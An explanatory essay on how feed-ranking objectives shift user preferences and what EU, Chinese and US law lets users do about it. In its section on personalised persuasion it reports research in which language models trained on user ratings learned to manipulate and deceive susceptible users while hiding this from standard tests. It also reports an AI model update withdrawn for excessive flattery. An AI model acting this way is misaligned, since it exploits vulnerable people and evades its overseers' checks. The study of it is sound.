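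If users' preferred values of w had a standard deviation of 0.2, Mia's move from 0.5 to 0.8 would be 1.5 standard deviations, more than twelve times the average effect on the X index. But small shifts can still decide a close vote. In the poll of 100 users, 60 wanted a value of w that put B first. If the feed had moved 11 of them to 0.9, the median would have been 0.9 and A would have won.

### Personalised persuasion and chatbots

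A chatbot with a memory could in principle do more, because it can argue with each person and adjust to their replies. The evidence that personalisation makes it more persuasive is mixed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or the model. When the model had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the cases where one side did better. Without those facts, it did not significantly outperform people. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested written political messages on 8,587 people and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between messages GPT-4 had tailored to the reader and those it had not.

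The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), involved nearly 77,000 participants. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, while personalisation had a much smaller effect. An auditor who checks only what a chatbot knows about a person may therefore miss the larger influence of how its operator trained it. These experiments measured opinions on particular issues after brief exposure, and none followed users through a year of conversations with a system that remembers them.

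Training on users' approval risks teaching a system to manipulate susceptible users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn positive ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful replies. The models learned to give such replies. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models still learned to recognise them and behaved well with everybody else. Standard tests often missed the problem, and attempts to train it away worked only partly and sometimes made it subtler. Because the users were simulated and the main model was small, the study shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

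A milder case occurred in practice in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Because users' approval was part of the cause, their ratings alone were unlikely to expose the fault.

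### What an operator or auditor can check

The simplest check is a baseline survey. The operator asks new users which w they want before they see the feed, and asks again later. The survey takes each person a minute or two. If the average among 1,000 people rises from 0.50 to 0.62 in three months, the survey has detected a change, but it can't identify the cause. People may have learned what a setting is like to use, which is a good reason to change one's mind. The check also comes too late for existing users, and another feed may already have shaped what new users want.

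A randomised comparison group helps show how much of the change the feed caused. If similar people who got a different feed moved from 0.50 to 0.58 over the same months, the choice of feed accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.12 rise. The operator has to choose the comparison feed, and a random feed, a date-ordered feed and a feed at w = 0.5 could each give a different answer, because every feed influences the people who see it. The comparison also misses anything that affects both groups, such as creators making more videos like A.

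Comparison groups may need to be large. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16 people divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.12 needs about 1,100 people per group, and one of 0.03 needs nearly 18,000, though using baseline answers can reduce these numbers. People also drop out. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. A platform with millions of users could easily recruit enough people to allow for this, but it should ask for their consent, which Facebook failed to do properly in its emotion experiment.

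An average can hide large changes in a small number of users. If the feed moved 2 per cent of users from 0.5 to 0.8 and didn't affect the rest, the average would rise by only 0.006. The operator should therefore also compare how many people in each group changed a lot, and look separately at those likely to be vulnerable.

Having users choose again after a break can reveal influence that fades. Mia might stop using the feed for two weeks and then choose w again. If she returns to 0.5, her 0.8 probably depended on recent exposure. Some effects seem to fade quickly. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people reported less anger and sadness while using the calmer feed, but a survey afterwards found no significant difference. If Mia still wants 0.8, the feed may have changed her lastingly, as the X experiment suggests can happen. She would also come back to the same profile and followed accounts,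 so a fair test would let her start with a fresh account. The test also requires two weeks without a service she likes, and people who agree to that may be less attached to the feed than those who refuse.

The operator can also make permission expire every six months, so that Mia has to authorise the objective again. This would catch settings she has forgotten and changes of mind she has never acted on. It would do little about a preference that the feed has already changed, because if the feed has led Mia to want 0.8, she will approve 0.8. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues make the same point about systems that periodically relearn what a person wants. Frequent requests would also train people to click "yes" without reading.

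Renewal would be more useful if it included a record showing that Mia chose 0.5 in March, that the feed has since shown her mostly videos like A, and that she now seems to prefer 0.8. She might decide that her taste has improved, or she might be annoyed. The operator could also apply a stricter rule to changes that benefit it. Mia could move from 0.8 to 0.5 at once, but a move from 0.5 to 0.8 would need a second confirmation after a break. This would sometimes delay a sincere change of mind, but by two weeks at most.

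Operators have little reason to look for shifts that earn them money, so somebody else needs to be able to run these checks. The browser extensions already let outsiders run some of them without a platform's cooperation. But the extension that Stray and colleagues used worked only on desktop computers. To test the mobile apps, an auditor would need the operator to assign the comparison groups and hand over the results.

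## What the law already requires

Most of the measures that could give Mia a say have so far depended on the operator's goodwill, but the law also requires some of them, especially in the European Union. Suppose Mia lives there and her feed has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the strictest rules for platforms apply to it.

### The threshold for contesting a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers feeds, chatbots and walking apps because they all process personal data. Article 15 entitles Mia to a copy of the data an operator holds about her. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities extend this to her profile and the categories the operator has put her in. Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected. She could try to use both articles to see and correct the mistaken prediction of 0.20 for video B,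 if the operator stores it. Neither article covers w, because w is not data about her.

If an operator relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for profiling, Article 21 of the GDPR lets a user object for reasons to do with her own situation. The operator must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The right to object to profiling for direct marketing is absolute. An operator might try to avoid objections by claiming that personalisation is part of its contract with users. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), where it doubted that Facebook needed to personalise content to provide a social network.

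Article 22 of the GDPR contains the right to contest. It protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect them. Operators may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, and can also give their view and contest the decision.

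Under the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, a decision may meet the threshold if it significantly affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, has a prolonged effect, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. Targeted advertising typically falls short under the guidelines, although it may qualify if it exploits known vulnerabilities. Mia could point to the effects of a year of rankings, but she would still have no single decision to contest. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice read "decision" broadly, treating a credit agency's score as a decision where lenders draw strongly on it. But the score mattered because a refused loan followed from it, and nothing comparable follows from putting video A first, even if Mia's profile determines her feed in the same way.

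The threshold also restricts inspection, because the GDPR clearly requires operators to explain a system's logic only above it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used the data, and that a formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the customer's right of access. The customer can therefore learn more about the credit check than Mia can about her feed.

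If Mia crossed the threshold, a member of staff would have to look again at the ranking, but nobody would have to reconsider w. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about a similar case, a French system that scores 13 million households for possible welfare fraud. The experts stressed that explanation and contestation achieve little if the policy behind a system is flawed.

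In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the digital omnibus. The new Article 22 would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also specify that a contract can require an automated decision even if a person could have made it. The threshold for which decisions the article covers would stay, as would the right to human review. Another change would let operators refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data, and an operator might use this against someone gathering evidence.

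### What platforms must disclose and offer

The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with ranking directly. It has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and to the rest since February 2024. The act doesn't cover a walking app such as HeartSteps, because the app doesn't publish material from its users.

Article 27 requires platforms, except small firms, to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance, but the article doesn't mention numerical weights. Mia's operator could probably comply by writing that it considers whether she will finish a video and whether she will find it worth her time, and that finishing counts for more because it reliably indicates interest. She could work out that w is above 0.5, but not whether it is above 2/3, so she couldn't tell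 which video ranks first.

If a platform offers several ways of ranking, Article 27(3) requires a control that lets users choose between them at any time, in the part of the app where the ranked content appears. The article doesn't require platforms to offer a choice of objective. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling.

Refusing profiling is not the same as changing the objective, though. Suppose Mia's operator replaces its predictions about her with averages for all viewers.

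| | Average chance of finishing | Average chance of finding it worthwhile | Score at w = 0.9 | Score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.525 | 0.425 |
| Video B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.455 | 0.475 |

The feed now has no information about Mia, but A still comes first because w is still 0.9. Some real options work roughly like this. When TikTok introduced its version in August 2023, it said people who turned personalisation off would see videos popular where they live and around the world. A feed in date order would avoid the problem but would also ignore whether anyone found the videos worthwhile.

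Other duties work without any action by users. Under Articles 34 and 35, the largest platforms must assess at least once a year whether their services, including their recommender systems, create risks to such things as mental well-being, elections and fundamental rights, and must reduce the risks they find. Article 40 lets the Commission demand an explanation of how a ranking system works and how the company tests it. Since October 2025 approved researchers have also been able to apply for internal data to study these risks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, as Economx's *Veszélyben a TikTok Európában?* reports. A regulator or auditor can therefore find out that w is 0.9, but has no general duty to tell Mia.

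The DSA's complaints procedure covers decisions such as removing a post, restricting its visibility or suspending an account. A creator can use it, but a viewer who dislikes a ranking can't. Mia can complain to her national regulator that the operator has broken the Act, but setting w at 0.9 does not in itself break it. The Act comes closest to providing for participation in recital 90, part of its explanatory preamble, under which platforms should "where appropriate" involve representatives of users and affected groups in assessing and reducing risks. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties on their own.

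### A feed choice that lasts

Dutch users have obtained a more durable choice of feed through the courts. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025. Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but these were hard to find, and the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved between certain sections.

On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam found Meta in breach of Articles 27(3) and 38 of the DSA. As Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design*, the court reasoned that a user who switches profiling off has acted deliberately, and that moving to another part of the app cannot plausibly count as a decision to switch it back on. The court also held that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and breaches Article 25, which bans manipulative interfaces. It ordered Meta to keep each user's choice and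 to make the option easy to reach. The order covers only users in the Netherlands (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

Meta said that the changes would take six to twelve months. It made them by 6 January 2026, about three months after the judgment, though some 4 per cent of users had to wait until at least mid-March. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The penalty is €100,000 a day, so it would reach the new limit after 100 days instead of 50.

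Meta dropped its challenge to the finding of a breach in this appeal but told the court that it will contest the finding in separate proceedings. According to Fabbri, Meta has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, and the Commission has issued no official interpretation of Article 27(3). Bits of Freedom had also complained that the feed without profiling lacked important functions. The courts ordered nothing about this because the group had not made a claim about it, so an operator could still try to make that kind of feed unattractive.

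The judgment concerns a choice between two feeds. Its reasoning should also protect a choice of w if an operator offered one, because Article 27(3) covers any option that changes the order of what people see. An operator can avoid this by not offering the choice.

### Regulators and the weight on viewing time

The Commission has come closer to addressing the objective itself. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll and autoplay, broke the DSA, and it said the company should adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reported.

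A preliminary finding against Meta followed on 10 July. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the European Commission asks Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". The Commission considered the existing safeguards weak because people can easily dismiss the time reminders and parents need skill and effort to use the controls. A report by researchers at New York University and Northeastern University, cited in *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (Duffy, 2026), found that 66 per cent of Instagram's youth safety tools either didn't work or were too hard for a young person to find. Meta disputes the Commission's findings and points to its teen accounts, which let parents cap daily use at 15 minutes.

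The most specific demand came on 6 November 2026, when the European Commission called on TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences and stop using viewing time as a signal. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which people who watch videos about sadness or body image get more and more of them. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports the reasoning that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what users expressly ask for.

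Mbioh's *Beyond Possessive Agency* reproduces a simplified version of TikTok's formula that the New York Times obtained in 2021. It adds up four weighted predictions: whether the user will like the video, whether they will comment on it, whether they will play it, and for how long. A demand to ignore viewing time is therefore a demand to set the last of these weights to zero. The equivalent for Mia would be w = 0, which puts B first by 0.60 to 0.20.

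TikTok says the findings are "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. All three findings are still preliminary. If the Commission confirms them, it can impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the Meta finding as contestable. Article 35 of the Act mentions adapting recommender systems as one way to reduce risk but doesn't say which objectives are acceptable, which leaves room for dispute.

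### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

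Harm may build up over time, which helps anyone complaining about a feed. Mia would still have to show that ranking by a high w is a manipulative technique and that the harm is significant, and a year of mildly regretted evenings probably wouldn't count as significant. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion rather than manipulation when the algorithm is transparent and users have controls. An operator that disclosed w and offered a slider would therefore be safer under Article 5, even if few people used it.

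Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. As under the GDPR, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to put the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms on the high-risk list, but the final Act left them off, so users can't use Article 86 to get an explanation of their feeds.

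### Tags in China, minors in the United States

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, go further than the EU's in two respects. Article 17 requires operators to let users choose or delete the tags that describe their personal characteristics, and switch off personalised recommendation. If Mia's profile contained the tag "celebrity gossip", she could delete it herself, whereas a European user has to ask for her data and then demand a correction. Mia would have direct control over part of her user model, but deleting the tag would not change w.

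The rules also restrict the systems' objectives. Article 8 forbids algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and Article 16 requires operators to publish their systems' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. In a campaign that began in November 2024, authorities told platforms to stop feeding people near-identical content to keep them hooked. But the state interprets these restrictions. Operators whose services can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the state, and Article 6 requires them to uphold "mainstream" values. Users can submit complaints, but they have no role in setting the objectives.

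American states have concentrated on children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both signed in 2024, bar platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Broadly, they define such a feed as one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or her device. Posts from accounts she has chosen to follow are exempt. If Mia were 15, the ban would cover her feed whether w was 0.5 or 0.9, because both settings use predictions about her. These laws regulate the user model and let a parent decide, but the parent doesn't learn w either.

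New York's ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand while litigation continued. Engadget reported in November 2026 that Google, Meta and TikTok had sued California over a newer law that bars platforms from giving under-16s access to potentially addictive features.

### What Mia can do with these rights

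The table sums up her position under the European rules.

| Can Mia… | What she gets | What she doesn't get |
|---|---|---|
| learn w? | The main criteria in words, and her own data | The number, which regulators and auditors can obtain |
| refuse profiling? | A feed without it, and in the Netherlands a choice that lasts | A say in how that feed ranks videos |
| challenge w? | A complaint to a regulator if the operator has broken the law | A review of w on its merits |
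| take part in setting w? | Any control the operator chooses to offer | A vote, a seat or a right to negotiate |

The law does most to help users opt out and least to help them take part in choosing the objective. Officials and approved researchers have strong powers to inspect the system, while Mia gets only a paragraph in the terms and conditions. The last two rows show that the objective is within the law's reach, because the Commission may force TikTok to change its weights, which no user can do. Users would then get a different objective without having helped to choose it.

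The EU's directive on platform work, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, requires companies such as Uber to inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems that manage workers. Consultation, like the negotiations that Sweden required in 1977, is weaker than a veto, but drivers' representatives can at least ask why a system rewards what it does. The directive has no counterpart for passengers or people who watch videos.

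### An off switch for addictive features

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Its Article 10 would ban manipulative design on every trader's website or app. The DSA's ban covers only online platforms and excludes practices already covered by consumer or data protection law (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The new rules would therefore reach commercial navigation apps, chatbots and health apps. According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, an authority that found a breach of the chapter on addictive design would not have to prove that the design had affected consumers' decisions, so it would not need the behavioural evidence that is hardest to collect.

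Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, users would be able to turn off features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, says in TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* that the law will "put consumers back in control". Critics object that the features would be on by default. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, says that a switch hidden in the settings puts all the responsibility on users, when the apps are designed to undermine that choice. Her Socialist group wants non-personalised recommendations by default and explicit consent for addictive features. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal on behalf of the campaign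 group European Digital Rights but also thinks it leaves too much to users.

The critics have the stronger argument, because defaults strongly influence people and few people explore settings. But under their alternative, a default without personalisation, the operator would still decide what the default feed rewards. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal but question its scope, coherence and ability to protect people effectively. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

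### The user the law has in mind

Mbioh makes the more basic objection that the GDPR, the DSA, the AI Act and Britain's Online Safety Act all treat agency as something a person possesses. They assume that the user has wishes and that the platform is a separate tool that reflects or interferes with them. But if the user and the platform together shape what the user does, information and choices come too late, because the platform has already influenced the wishes they are meant to serve. Mbioh calls for law that starts from the relationship between user and platform.

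Mbioh argues, in part, that platforms have so much data that the gap between what they predict and what users do almost disappears, and with it the line between a person's intention and the platform's direction. This doesn't follow for individuals. If a million viewers each have a 0.60 chance of finishing a video, the operator can predict the share who finish to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but Mia will still stop before the end four times in ten. Mbioh acknowledges that data about one person is noisy, but he doesn't explain how accurate predictions about a crowd would erase her separate will.

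His criticism of the law does not depend on that claim. If the feed has already changed what Mia wants, she will leave profiling on, and her consent will be valid as long as she gave it freely and knew what she was agreeing to. The AI Act's test of whether she made a decision she would not otherwise have made is close to a test for an induced preference shift, but it applies only where there is a manipulative technique and significant harm. The duty to assess risks fits his view better, because it covers a system's effects on people whether or not they agreed. Even so, when the Commission found fault with TikTok's loop, it told the company to rely more on explicit preferences, which the loop could also have shaped.

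Regulators have reasons to rely on disclosure, opt-outs and risk assessment. People want different things from a feed, and an opt-out lets one person leave without changing anyone else's. A government that set w would be deciding what millions of people see, and the Chinese rules illustrate the danger. Officials also know much less than operators do. In August 2025 the Commission was still seeking contractors to model how people interact with recommender systems, including how often they change their settings. Fabbri suggests that the Commission may prefer to react to companies' designs because companies could easily challenge its own idea of a compliant feed on technical grounds. Risk assessment makes the companies do the first analysis, and it can cover harms that no individual would notice.

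These are good reasons for the state not to choose w, but weaker reasons for leaving the choice to the operator, because a law could require operators to consult users about w, or to offer them a range of values, without favouring any value. Regulators would have to make few of the technical judgements they find hard, although somebody would still have to check that the operator had applied the resulting value.
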